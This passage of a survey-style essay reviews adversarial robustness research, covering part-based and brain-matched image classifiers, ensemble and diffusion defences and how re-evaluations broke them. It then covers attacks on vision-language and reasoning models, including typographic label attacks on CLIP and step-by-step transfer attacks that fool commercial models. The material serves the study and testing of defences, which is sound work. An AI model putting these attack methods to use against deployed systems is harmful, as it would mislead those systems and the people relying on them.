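Sitawarin and colleagues emphasize a different comparison. They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training with an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, to bring all the networks to about 90% clean accuracy. At that level, robust accuracy was 7.7% for the ordinary network and 19.8% and 24.1% for the two part-based versions. A part-based classifier therefore gives up less clean accuracy to become robust, which is useful in practice, but its best robust accuracy was hardly higher than the ordinary network's.

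Successful attacks on these classifiers usually left the outlines of the parts intact but changed the class assigned to them. In an attacked image of a bird, the first stage might still find a head and a body in the right places but label them as a dog's. This weakness is expected if the part detectors are themselves neural networks that an attacker can fool.

### Checking the parts against stated knowledge

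ROCK, a classifier from Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Recognizing Object by Components with Human Prior Knowledge Enhances Adversarial Robustness*, adds explicit rules about which parts should touch. It works in four steps:

1. A network labels every pixel as a part of some object or as background.
2. For each part, the program keeps the largest connected patch and discards the rest.
3. For each class, it checks rules such as "a bird's head touches its torso".
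4. It scores each class by the rules that hold, and chooses the class with the highest score.

The score for a class is

score = (sum of N·P over the rules that hold) / (sum of N over all the rules for that class)

N is the number of times the link appears in the training pictures, and P is the network's total confidence over the pixels of the two parts. Suppose the only rules for birds are that the head touches the torso (N = 80) and that a wing touches the torso (N = 20). If an attack hides the wing, the head and torso still contribute 80% of their P to the score.

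Because the third step is a yes-or-no check of rules, it has no gradient for an attacker to follow. Li and colleagues therefore designed five adaptive attacks. Four push the part map towards something false, such as random parts or empty background. The fifth ignores that check and attacks the rest of the score. They also ran AutoAttack, using the gradient from whichever of the five had worked best.

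Without adversarial training, ROCK had a robust accuracy of 23.3% on ten classes of photographs at a budget of 1/255, compared with at most 3.9% for ordinary networks. At 2/255, half the usual budget for photographs of this size, ROCK's robust accuracy fell to 5.7%.

Much of the gain had little to do with parts or knowledge. The team tested simplified versions of ROCK against projected gradient descent at 1/255. Ordinary networks scored between 2.7% and 5.4% under this attack, while a version of ROCK that labelled each pixel with a whole object, such as "bird", scored 14.4%. Replacing objects with parts raised this to 19.4%, and adding the rules raised it to 27.5%. The gain from the rules is the least certain, because they also make the classifier harder to attack. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same lead researcher, warns that the step without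 a gradient may have caused ROCK's robustness to be overestimated.

With adversarial training, ROCK's advantage at a perturbation size of 8/255 depended on the training recipe. On 125 classes, using the plain recipe of Mądry and colleagues, ROCK scored 11.8% under AutoAttack and a standard network scored 10.5%. With a stronger recipe, ROCK scored 17.3% and the standard network scored 11.5%, although a larger standard network reached 14.2%.

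Rules about which parts touch can't be expected to stop an attacker who relabels the whole animal consistently. If every part of a bird becomes the matching part of a dog, the head still touches the torso and the torso still touches the legs. The rules help most when an attack scatters the part labels across the map. A rule that only birds satisfy, such as one about wings, would help more, but an attacker could try to hide the wings.

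Scott Freitas and colleagues used a similar check in UnMask (2020) to detect attacks. UnMask extracts the parts of an object and treats the image as an attack if those parts don't fit the predicted label. Sitawarin and colleagues point out that UnMask's tests did not include an attacker who adapts to the check.

### Part labels for all of ImageNet

Both of these classifiers learned from small collections of photographs, since few come with outlined parts. For PartImageNet++, 50 annotators spent about 8,000 hours outlining parts in 100 photographs for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. A network trained on these outlines then labeled the parts in the other 1.2 million training pictures.

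Li and colleagues used the labels to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network. They added small side branches that had to predict the part map from the network's inner layers, then removed them after training. The finished classifier therefore has the normal structure, with no rule-based step that obscures gradients, which makes AutoAttack a fairer test than it was for ROCK. Both networks below were trained on L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255.

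| Attack | Adversarial training alone | With part labels added |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.1% | 67.8% |
| L-infinity, 4/255 | 38.1% | 39.1% |
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 12.6% | 13.6% |
| L2, budget 2 | 21.6% | 24.3% |
| L1, budget 75 | 5.0% | 6.2% |

With 10,000 test images, sampling error could shift a figure near 39% by about one point, but the part labels helped against all four attacks. They helped most against L2 attacks, which the training didn't include. This is some evidence that human-like cues protect against a wider range of changes. But the effect is small for 8,000 hours of labelling, given that a larger network and more pictures have raised robust accuracy on ImageNet by more than ten points.

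The same study measured how often networks and people made mistakes on the same distorted pictures, after allowing for chance. A higher score means the network's errors were more like people's. An ordinary network scored 0.195, one trained with part labels scored 0.204, one trained adversarially without part labels scored 0.252, and one trained with both scored 0.261. Adversarial training alone therefore raised the score about six times as much as part labels alone did.

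Part labels may also help for a reason unrelated to human vision. *Feature Averaging* (2024) argues that gradient descent tends to blend several features into one unit, which makes the network easier to attack, and that more detailed labels improve robustness. The paper links this result to the part-based classifier of Sitawarin and colleagues. If the paper is right, labels for different breeds of dog might provide some of the same robustness as labels for heads and tails.

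### Copying brains and human judgements

Other groups have tried to copy human or animal vision without deciding in advance which cues matter. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness to Image Perturbations* (2020), Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues found that networks whose responses better matched neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, tended to keep more accuracy under white-box attacks. They then replaced the first layers of several networks with a fixed model of V1, which filters images for edges at particular angles and adds random noise like that of real neurons.

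Without adversarial training, the new networks were more robust than the originals. But the L-infinity perturbations tested were no larger than 1/255, a quarter of the usual budget for ImageNet. V1 responds to edges and patterns rather than whole objects, so this result shows that brain-like processing can improve robustness without concepts.

In a later study, *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations* (2022), Dapello and colleagues recorded from the part of the brain most closely tied to recognising objects in six macaques. They then trained networks to reproduce the recordings while still labelling objects correctly. The more closely a network matched the recordings, the more it agreed with people's answers and the more robust it was to white-box attacks. The improvements carried over to pictures in a different style but not to kinds of object missing from the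 training set, which suggests that the networks had not acquired a general human way of seeing.

In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness* (2024), Zhenan Shao and colleagues trained networks to match the brain activity of people looking at photographs, using one area of the visual cortex at a time. Networks trained to match later areas in the visual pathway, which respond more to objects and less to simple patterns, were more robust to attacks and made more human-like decisions.

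We would expect this ordering if robustness grows with semantic level. However, guidance from later areas also made the networks' outputs change more smoothly as the image changed, and smoothness alone makes a classifier harder to attack. Shao and colleagues argue that smoothness is not the full explanation, because ordinary smoothing methods produced different internal representations. Copying the brain site by site may give a network only limited robustness, because Guo and colleagues found that single sites in a monkey's brain were about as sensitive to attacks as units in adversarially trained networks.

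Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's judgements instead, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025). Their data came from a task in which people see three objects and choose the odd one out. They trained a teacher network to imitate these choices, used it to produce a much larger set of artificial judgements, and adjusted other vision networks to match these judgements. The adjusted networks organised objects more as people do, with animals near other animals and tools near other tools.

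They also did better on unfamiliar kinds of data, including ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. Although researchers call these photographs "natural adversarial examples", nobody altered them to fool the network being tested. The improvement is evidence of better generalisation, but it doesn't show how the networks would respond to an attacker who can compute their gradients.

### Why defences look stronger than they are

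Adding human-like components to a classifier usually makes it more complicated, and complicated classifiers are harder to test. Several features commonly make an attack fail even though the classifier isn't robust:

- A step that gives a yes-or-no answer has no useful gradient. An attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation while calculating the attack.
- A random step makes the gradient different each time. The attacker can average it over many runs.
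- A system with several parts may survive an attack aimed at one of them. The attacker needs a loss that takes all of them into account.

Testing a defence with a weak adaptive attack isn't enough to show that it is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, defeated thirteen defences published at leading machine-learning conferences, although the designers had tried adaptive attacks themselves. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* describes a defence that chooses at random among several networks. It appeared much more robust than a single network under an adapted version of projected gradient descent, but it did worse than a single adversarially trained network under an attack designed for such ensembles.

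The test code sometimes contains simple mistakes too. Security researcher Nicholas Carlini reports in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* that changing one line of code reduced a published defence's accuracy to 0%.

*Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence based on the natural structure of images. It uses a second network, trained to recognise when two cropped and recoloured pictures came from the same photograph. Attacks on the classifier also disrupted this second network, so before classifying an image, the system adds a small change that restores the second network's performance.

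They reported gains of over 7.5 points on CIFAR-10 and over 3 points on ImageNet. They also argued that an attacker who knew about the repair would have to split the perturbation budget between two goals, and so would do less damage. But in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), Francesco Croce, Sven Gowal and colleagues retested several defences that adapt while classifying, including this one, and found that none significantly improved on ordinary fixed defences.

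### A vote among resolutions and layers

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) is an ambitious recent attempt to get robustness from human-like vision. Fort had criticised adversarial training as enumeration, and this was his alternative. The design is based on the fact that a person never sees an object as one still, sharp frame, because the eyes constantly make small movements and vision is blurred away from the centre.

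To imitate this, the classifier makes four versions of each CIFAR-10 picture, 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across. It shifts each version by up to three pixels, adds noise, slightly alters the contrast and colour, and enlarges the smaller versions to the original size. The network receives all four together, as a picture with twelve values per pixel instead of three.

The other component is a vote. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on each inner layer of a network and found that an attack on the final answer hardly affected most of the earlier layers. When the network's output had changed from "dog" to "car", the middle layers still indicated a dog. Averaging the layers' scores would let one badly fooled layer outweigh the others, so they designed a rule called CrossMax:

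1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores.
2. For each class, subtract the highest remaining score that any layer gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score among the layers, and choose the class for which this is largest.

When the voters are equally good networks, the rule uses the median in the last step. Suppose one network scores "cat" at 4 and "dog" at 1, a second scores them at 3 and 2, and an attack has pushed a third network's scores to 0 and 20. The averages are 2.3 for "cat" and 7.7 for "dog", so the attack succeeds if the scores are averaged. After the first step, the three networks' scores are 0 and −3, 0 and −1, and −20 and 0. The second step changes nothing, because the highest score for each class is already 0. The medians are 0 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", so the vote correctly picks "cat".

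Without adversarial training, the combined system reached about 72% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under the version of AutoAttack for randomized classifiers, with perturbations of up to 8/255. Light adversarial training raised these figures to 78% and 51%, which would have beaten every model on the leaderboard. Attacks on the system also produced changes that people could recognise as features of the target class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed that if attacks on a model usually look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust.

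The original results gave reasons for caution. The CIFAR-10 figure came from only 128 test images, so its margin of error is about eight points either way. The multi-resolution input alone gave 41%, a vote among layers raised this to 53%, and a further vote among three such systems raised it to 72%. The larger of these two increases came from combining similar classifiers, which adds no new human-like cue. The final figures also came from AutoAttack at its default settings, not from an adaptive attack designed for this defence.

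Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, ran an adaptive test and concluded that the random changes and the voting rule were masking the gradient. The vote could do this because only one layer supplies the third-highest score for a class at any moment, so the attacker can use the gradient only to change that layer. Once its score rises, another layer may take its place, and the attacker has to start on that one. This slows the attack but does not ensure that it fails.

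The first version of the re-evaluation reported that accuracy fell to 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025), Fort showed that the attack code had a bug, which let some changes reach 160/255, twenty times the permitted size. Zhang and colleagues published corrected figures the next month:

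| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original claim, no adversarial training | 72% | 48% |
| Re-evaluation, before the adaptive attack | 62% | 48% |
| Re-evaluation, after the adaptive attack | 11% | 14% |
| Leading adversarially trained network | 74% | 43% |

Fort is right that the defence keeps some robustness, since an ordinary network would score about 0%. But 11% is a quarter of what Mądry and colleagues' network achieved in 2017, and a better attack could lower it further. Fort also notes that attacks on strong versions of the system often look like the target class to people, even when they stay within the size limit, and suggests that researchers reconsider how they measure robustness. Invalid images could explain part of the drop but are unlikely to explain most of it, because people still labelled the large majority of images correctly when Bartoldson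 and colleagues showed them attacks of the same size on another network.

The case also weakens the proposed link between meaningful attacks and robustness, because the attacks on this classifier looked meaningful to people, yet it failed on almost nine images in ten. The gains from part-based classifiers have held up better so far, but they are much smaller, and the clearest of them come from models that also used adversarial training.

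### Asking which class best explains the picture

A generative classifier works backwards from the usual direction. For each class it estimates how likely that class would be to produce the picture, written p(x | y), and then applies Bayes' rule:

p(y | x) is proportional to p(x | y) · p(y)

When all classes are equally common, the classifier chooses the class under which the image is most probable. This is the third reading of "semantic", in which the classifier models how images arise.

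Schott and colleagues built such a classifier for handwritten digits in the same 2018 study that exposed the weakness of Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network. They trained a separate generator for each digit. To classify a picture, their program searches for the inputs that make each generator reproduce it most closely, then compares the results. They used no adversarial training and tested the classifier with many attacks, including one designed for its structure. An attacker typically needed an L2 change of about 2.3 to fool it, compared with about 1.4 for the adversarially trained network, and the altered digits often looked ambiguous to people. But the classifier was weak against L-infinity attacks unless the pixels were first rounded to black or white.

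The approach did not transfer easily to photographs. Ethan Fetaya and colleagues reported in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) that their generative classifiers were robust on MNIST but lost that robustness completely on CIFAR-10. The models learned to assign probabilities to images without learning much about what separates the classes.

Diffusion models have since made the approach more successful. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and it can take a class label as an extra input. A diffusion classifier adds noise to an image, predicts that noise using each label in turn, and chooses the class with the smallest average error. If the image shows a cat, the label "cat" should help the model separate the animal from the noise.

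In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023), Huanran Chen and colleagues reported that this method reached 75.67% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against adaptive attacks with a budget of 8/255. The model had no adversarial training, yet this result would put it slightly ahead of the best adversarially trained networks. But the classifier uses random noise and adjusts each image before labelling it. Both features often obstruct attacks, and RobustBench excludes classifiers that have them. The figure also rests on the designers' own attacks, so, after the multi-resolution case, it needs independent confirmation.

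A second result from Chen and colleagues doesn't depend on the strength of any attack. In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (2024), they certified robust accuracies of over 80% at an L2 budget of 0.25 and over 70% at 0.5, again on CIFAR-10 and without adversarial training. The guarantee comes from classifying many noisy copies of an image and taking the most common label. If the noise has standard deviation σ and a share p of the copies get the right label, no change smaller than

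σ · z(p)

can alter the majority, where z(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 98%, this distance is about 0.51. Nobody can test every noisy copy, so the guarantee holds with very high probability rather than absolute certainty.

These certified figures are lower bounds, while the 84.86% robust accuracy of the best adversarially trained network that Zekai Wang and colleagues reported at the L2 budget of 0.5 is an upper estimate. So the diffusion classifier could be more or less robust than that network. Either way, it classifies most attacked images correctly without having trained on any, which is more than any of the part-based or brain-matched classifiers has been shown to do at a standard budget.

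The robustness may come more from coping with noise than from explaining the picture. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used a diffusion model only to remove noise, then passed the cleaned picture to an ordinary classifier. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 budget of 0.5, without retraining either network. For images of that size, the budget allows a typical change of about a third of a brightness step per value, so this is far from the standard L-infinity test. But the classifier had no model of how the classes produce images. The diffusion model helped because it had learned what clean photographs look like.

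## Whether vision-language and reasoning models resist adversarial images

The part-based, brain-matched and generative classifiers don't reason in language, which is one sense of "semantic" understanding. Vision-language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini can describe a photograph and reason from its details to a conclusion. If that kind of understanding were enough for robustness, small perturbations shouldn't make these models describe the wrong object. In tests from 2025 and 2026, small perturbations often did, which is evidence that such understanding isn't sufficient for robustness, though it may still be necessary.

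### How a picture reaches the language model

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design of a vision-language model in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. An image encoder turns the pixels into vectors (lists of numbers). A connecting stage converts these vectors into a form that a language model can use, and the language model writes an answer based on them and the user's question. Many systems take their encoder from CLIP. LLaVA, an open model used in many experiments, has a CLIP encoder that divides a 336-by-336-pixel image into 576 patches and produces a vector for each.

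If E is the encoder and G is the language model, then

answer = G(E(x), question)

The language model G receives only the output of the image encoder E, not the pixels. Suppose an attacker could alter a photograph x of a weevil to produce an image x′ for which E(x′) exactly equals E(t), where t is a photograph of a ladybird. G would then receive the same input for x′ and t, so it could not tell them apart however much it reasoned.

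Real attacks only bring the vectors closer together. For example, 500 of the 576 vectors might shift towards the ladybird while the others still carry traces of the weevil's long snout. A model that lists the insect's details before naming it might then find the conflict and correct its first answer. A system could also crop or enlarge part of the picture and encode it again, which might stop the perturbation from working. Whether reasoning helps therefore depends on how much correct information the encoder passes on.

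### When reading causes the mistake

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied CLIP, which can score noise as a better match for a caption than a real photograph. They found single units in its image encoder that respond to one concept in several forms. One unit responds to pictures of spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responds to piggy banks and the text "$$$".

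Such units allow a written word to take the place of an object, though they might appeal to people who want classifiers to work at a higher semantic level. To measure this effect, Goh and colleagues printed a short text at the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They counted an attack as successful if it changed the most likely class to the target.

| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success |
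|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a shorter account of the same research, points out that the attack needs only pen and paper.

The text is plainly visible, so this is an unrestricted attack. A person can read "pizza" on a picture of a chihuahua and still see a dog. The word that misleads CLIP is also meaningful to people, and a classifier that couldn't read would have no particular reason to answer "pizza". *QuISE* (2026) cites earlier research that links the error to how CLIP's encoder entangles written and visual concepts. Learning what written words mean made CLIP vulnerable here, because its encoder didn't also learn to reliably distinguish a word in the scene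 from the thing it names.

Later models handle written labels much better. For *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) took 1,162 photographs of 660 kinds of object, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. For comparison, they made a copy of each photograph with the word covered up. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Accuracy, word covered | Accuracy, word visible |
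|---|---|---|
| CLIP (the version LLaVA uses) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA, 13 billion weights | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA, 34 billion weights | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP chose the written word for about two thirds of the pictures. The two LLaVA models use the same CLIP encoder, so their 27-point difference must come from the rest of the system, most plausibly the language model. This is good evidence that a language model can correct for a misleading encoder when its vectors still contain information about the real object.

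The correction didn't require step-by-step reasoning, since the prompt asked these models to reply with a single letter. Better training data also helped, even without a language model. Westerhoff and colleagues tested ten versions of one CLIP-style network, each trained on a different collection of pictures, and accuracy with the words visible ranged from 68.4% to 91.8%. None of these figures is a worst case, because nobody adjusted the notes to fool a particular model.

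### Transfer attacks on commercial models

Pixel attacks are a harder test, because they can change most of what the encoder passes on. Recent attackers of commercial models aim at encoders like the models' own, which nobody did with the attacked CIFAR-10 images that GPT-4 labelled. The companies don't release the weights, so the attackers use open encoders instead:

1. Choose a photograph x and an unrelated target picture t.
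2. Take several open encoders, E₁ to E_M, whose gradients anyone can compute.
3. Find a small change δ that moves the photograph's vectors towards the target's in all of them.
4. Send the altered photograph to the commercial model and ask for a description.

The third step minimises

the sum of D(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(t)) over the M encoders, with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where D measures how different two sets of vectors are. The attack is black-box and relies on transfer.

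Early versions of these attacks mostly failed against commercial models. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* that the failed perturbations were spread almost evenly over the picture and contained little recognisable detail. The models often ignored them or gave vague answers with words such as "blurry" or "abstract". So the team designed M-Attack, which takes a random crop of the picture at each step, enlarges it, and moves its vectors towards the target's. Because the crops overlap and each covers at least half the picture, details of the target build up in particular places, especially near the centre.

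Li and colleagues used three versions of CLIP to make the perturbations and reported attack success rates above 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. They judged success by checking the models' descriptions for keywords from the target picture and by asking a GPT model to compare the descriptions.

Jia and colleagues' attack also matches the vectors of individual patches and varies the picture's brightness and colour balance while searching. They allowed changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual ImageNet budget, and tested 1,000 pairs of pictures. Each commercial model described both the altered photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then scored how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. M-Attack-v2 in the table is a later version of M-Attack.

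| Model | M-Attack-v2 | Attack of Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.3% | 82.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.5% | 77.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 81.2% |

The team tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026, and none was close to robust. The newer GPT and Claude models were somewhat harder to fool than the older ones, while the newer Gemini model was slightly easier to fool.

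Measured robustness again depends heavily on the attack. In the same study, the original M-Attack succeeded on GPT-5.5 only 28.5% of the time, and the weakest method in the comparison had an average success rate of 0.1% across six commercial models. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that GPT-5-series models resisted transferred attacks better than GPT-4.1-series models, as measured by whether a model classified an image and a text as matching. The newer models may be more robust in general, or the attack may just suit the older models better.

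### How far to trust the success rates

The weakest attack succeeded only 0.1% of the time, which suggests that GPT-4o almost never inflated the success rates by giving unrelated descriptions a score of 0.5, enough to count as a match. It is less clear how many of the successful descriptions left out the original object, because a description that mentioned both subjects might also have passed.

Most of the attacked pictures probably still show their original subject, because perturbations of the same size (16/255) biased people's choices by only a few points in experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues. Some might really show the target, though, since M-Attack adds recognisable details and a change of that size can be visible. To be more certain, researchers would need to ask people to describe the same attacked pictures.

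The success rates can also understate how often the models go wrong, because a targeted attack counts as a failure if the model describes neither the original object nor the target.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, report still higher best-case success rates for attacks on GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They cover parts of a photograph, ask a vision-language model about what remains, and use the changes in its answers to find the regions that matter most. The attack then concentrates the perturbation there. It succeeded up to 93% of the time when they questioned only an open model, and up to 97% when they questioned the commercial model itself. These are maximum rates, so they aren't directly comparable with the averages of Jia and colleagues.

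Some small open models seem much harder to fool than others. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), targeted attacks on Granite-Vision succeeded more than 45% of the time with larger perturbations, but those on Phi-3.5-Vision succeeded about 2% of the time at every perturbation size tested. Both models combine vision with language, so that can't explain the difference. Phi-3.5-Vision may be unusually robust, or the attack may be poorly suited to it.

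### Looking at the picture again

Encoding a picture a second time should help most if the perturbation is fragile. Jia and colleagues tested this indirectly by processing attacked pictures before sending them to six commercial models. These tests used only 100 pairs of pictures, and without processing, the attack succeeded more often on these pairs than on the full set.

| Processing before the model receives the picture | Attack success |
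|---|---|
| None | 85.5% |
| JPEG compression | 80.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 77.8% |
| Replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood | 60.5% |
| DISCO, a trained purification method | 58.7% |

Even the best of these methods left more than half of the attacks working. The attacker hadn't tailored the attacks to these methods, so an adaptive attack might succeed more often. Cropping may protect less than it seems to, because M-Attack trains its perturbations to work on many crops.

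A system that chose where to zoom in and compared several views might still do better than one fixed filter. The comparison would help only if the views disagreed, so it would not reveal the mistake if every crop produced the target's vectors.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Goh and colleagues compared CLIP's trouble with written labels to the Stroop effect, in which people name the colour of ink more slowly and less accurately when the ink spells the name of another colour. CLIP made many errors on the same task, and it couldn't spend longer on difficult cases. Reasoning models can, because they write out intermediate steps before answering, and developers can vary the number of steps.

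In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning for longer makes OpenAI's o1 models more robust. Unlike adversarial training, this approach doesn't require anyone to list the permitted attacks in advance. On many text tasks, such as arithmetic with misleading instructions inserted, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

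For their image task, they used o1-v, a version of o1 that accepts pictures. It had to choose the right class for pictures from Attack-Bard, a set of photographs that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool Google's Bard. Any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. Accuracy rose with more reasoning, but much less than on the text tasks. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) puts the attack success rate at 46% initially and 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown.

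Even this gain is hard to interpret as robustness. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs also rose, so longer reasoning may have made o1-v better at identifying objects in general. The attack was also weak by current standards, since nobody had adapted the pictures to o1-v. M-Attack, which was also black-box, succeeded more than 90% of the time on o1 when the model was asked to describe the picture. Li and colleagues report that it also transferred well to the reasoning versions of Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0.

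White-box attacks on open reasoning models do more damage. *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a model that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. On V*, a set of visual questions, attacks reduced its accuracy from 72% to 0.33%. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reasons in words, fell from 42% to 8.67%. Neither form of reasoning gave much protection, and because the models differ in other ways, the comparison doesn't show that reasoning in words is safer.

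The same study shows that transfer tests can be unreliable. Perturbations made on one latent-reasoning model reduced another's accuracy to 0% on V* but left it at 97.37% on a second set of questions. Commercial models might therefore do worse against white-box attacks than the transfer results suggest. Outsiders can't run such attacks without the weights, so they can't produce a figure comparable with those on RobustBench.

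### Reasoning with a more robust encoder

Bartoldson and Fort had both looked for alternatives to simply scaling up adversarial training. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, they and their colleagues proposed that extra reasoning helps more when attacked images resemble the model's training data. If the encoder's vectors are too distorted, the language model has little to reason about. Adversarial training could fix this by teaching the encoder to handle perturbed images.

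McDonald and colleagues compared three versions of LLaVA:

- The ordinary version had no adversarial training.
- FARE-LLaVA has a CLIP encoder that received a short round of adversarial training with a budget of 2/255.
- Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training throughout, on a web-sized collection of captioned pictures and then on visual instructions, with a budget of 8/255.

FARE's training goal addresses the problem of inherited errors directly. If E₀ is the original CLIP encoder, training adjusts a copy, E, to minimise the average over the training images of

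max ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖², over all changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A copy of the encoder learns to give an adversarial image nearly the same vectors that the original encoder gives the clean version. This training needs no class labels, and the language model can stay unchanged.

The team tested all three models on the 200 Attack-Bard images, offering 30 possible answers for each image. The models either answered immediately or wrote out their reasoning first.

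| Model | Clean, direct | Clean, reasoning | Attacked, direct | Attacked, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |

On attacked pictures, FARE-LLaVA without reasoning scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary LLaVA with reasoning, so the encoder mattered more than the reasoning. However, both hardened models were about ten points less accurate on clean pictures when they reasoned.

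On attacked pictures, reasoning added 6.5 points for ordinary LLaVA and 9.5 for the hardened FARE-LLaVA, a difference of six pictures out of 200. McDonald and colleagues emphasise that the benefit was statistically significant only in the hardened models. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the difference is small and their threshold of 0.01 happened to fall between the two p-values (0.042 and 0.0046).

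However, two much larger models in the study without this hardening also gained less from reasoning on attacked pictures than on clean ones, so their size evidently didn't protect them. With reasoning, accuracy on attacked pictures rose from 27.0% to 27.5% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B and from 13.0% to 18.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, although these models had to choose among 1,000 answers.

The most direct test used InternVL 3.5, an open model trained to reason at length. Letting it write thousands of tokens about each picture helped significantly only after the team had hardened its encoder. When shown a picture of a weevil, the hardened model mentioned the insect's snout 28 times and identified the insect correctly. The original model mentioned the snout four times, wrote that it was absent, and gave the wrong answer. Checking details can apparently correct a mistake, but only if the encoder has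 preserved those details.

These studies cover o1-v and open models. Jia and colleagues used a single prompt that asked for a short description. They compared models and attacks but didn't compare shorter with longer reasoning, so their results can't show whether the newest commercial models would resist attacks better if they reasoned for longer.

### White-box tests of the hardened models

Attack-Bard contains only transferred attacks, but McDonald and colleagues also ran white-box attacks designed to make the three LLaVA models give the wrong shape, colour or texture for an object, such as calling a football a cube. As a defence, they added text to the prompt that described the ball as round and told the model to trust the text if the image conflicted with it. They varied the amount of computation by repeating the description up to five times.

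The table gives the average number of attack steps needed for success, over 12 combinations of object and property.

| Model | 16/255, no added text | 16/255, repeated five times | 64/255, no added text | 64/255, repeated five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 5.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 18.8 | 27.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | none succeeded in 100 | none succeeded in 100 | 25.4 | 63.2 |

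The added text greatly slowed the attack on the hardened models, as long as the perturbation was not too far beyond what their training had covered, but hardly slowed it on ordinary LLaVA. This supports the idea that a language model needs a fairly robust encoder to benefit from extra computation.

But the experiment gives little evidence about recognising objects through reasoning, because the added text contained the right answer. The number of steps also measures the attacker's effort, and an attack that takes 63 steps instead of 25 still succeeds. With the larger budget, the successful attacks on Delta2-LLaVA visibly reshaped the ball into something like a cube, so some of those pictures may not be valid adversarial images.

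### What made the encoders robust

The hardened models have both the language abilities that one side considers important and the adversarial training that the other recommends. Comparing LLaVA with FARE-LLaVA helps separate their effects. Adversarial training of the encoder raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 38% to 56% without any improvement in the language model, so the gain came from the training, and LLaVA's language abilities alone weren't enough to achieve it.

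FARE's encoder had already learned from captions before its adversarial training, so this doesn't show that richer semantics are unnecessary. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence. It aligned adversarially trained image classifiers with CLIP so that they could work with text, then tested them on tasks they hadn't been specifically trained for. Encoders adversarially trained on captioned web pictures stayed much more robust than those trained only on ImageNet.

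Language may be part of the reason, since captions describe far more than a thousand class names can. But the better encoders were also larger and learned from many more pictures. Comparing them with an encoder of the same size, adversarially trained on the same web pictures without captions, would show how much language contributed.

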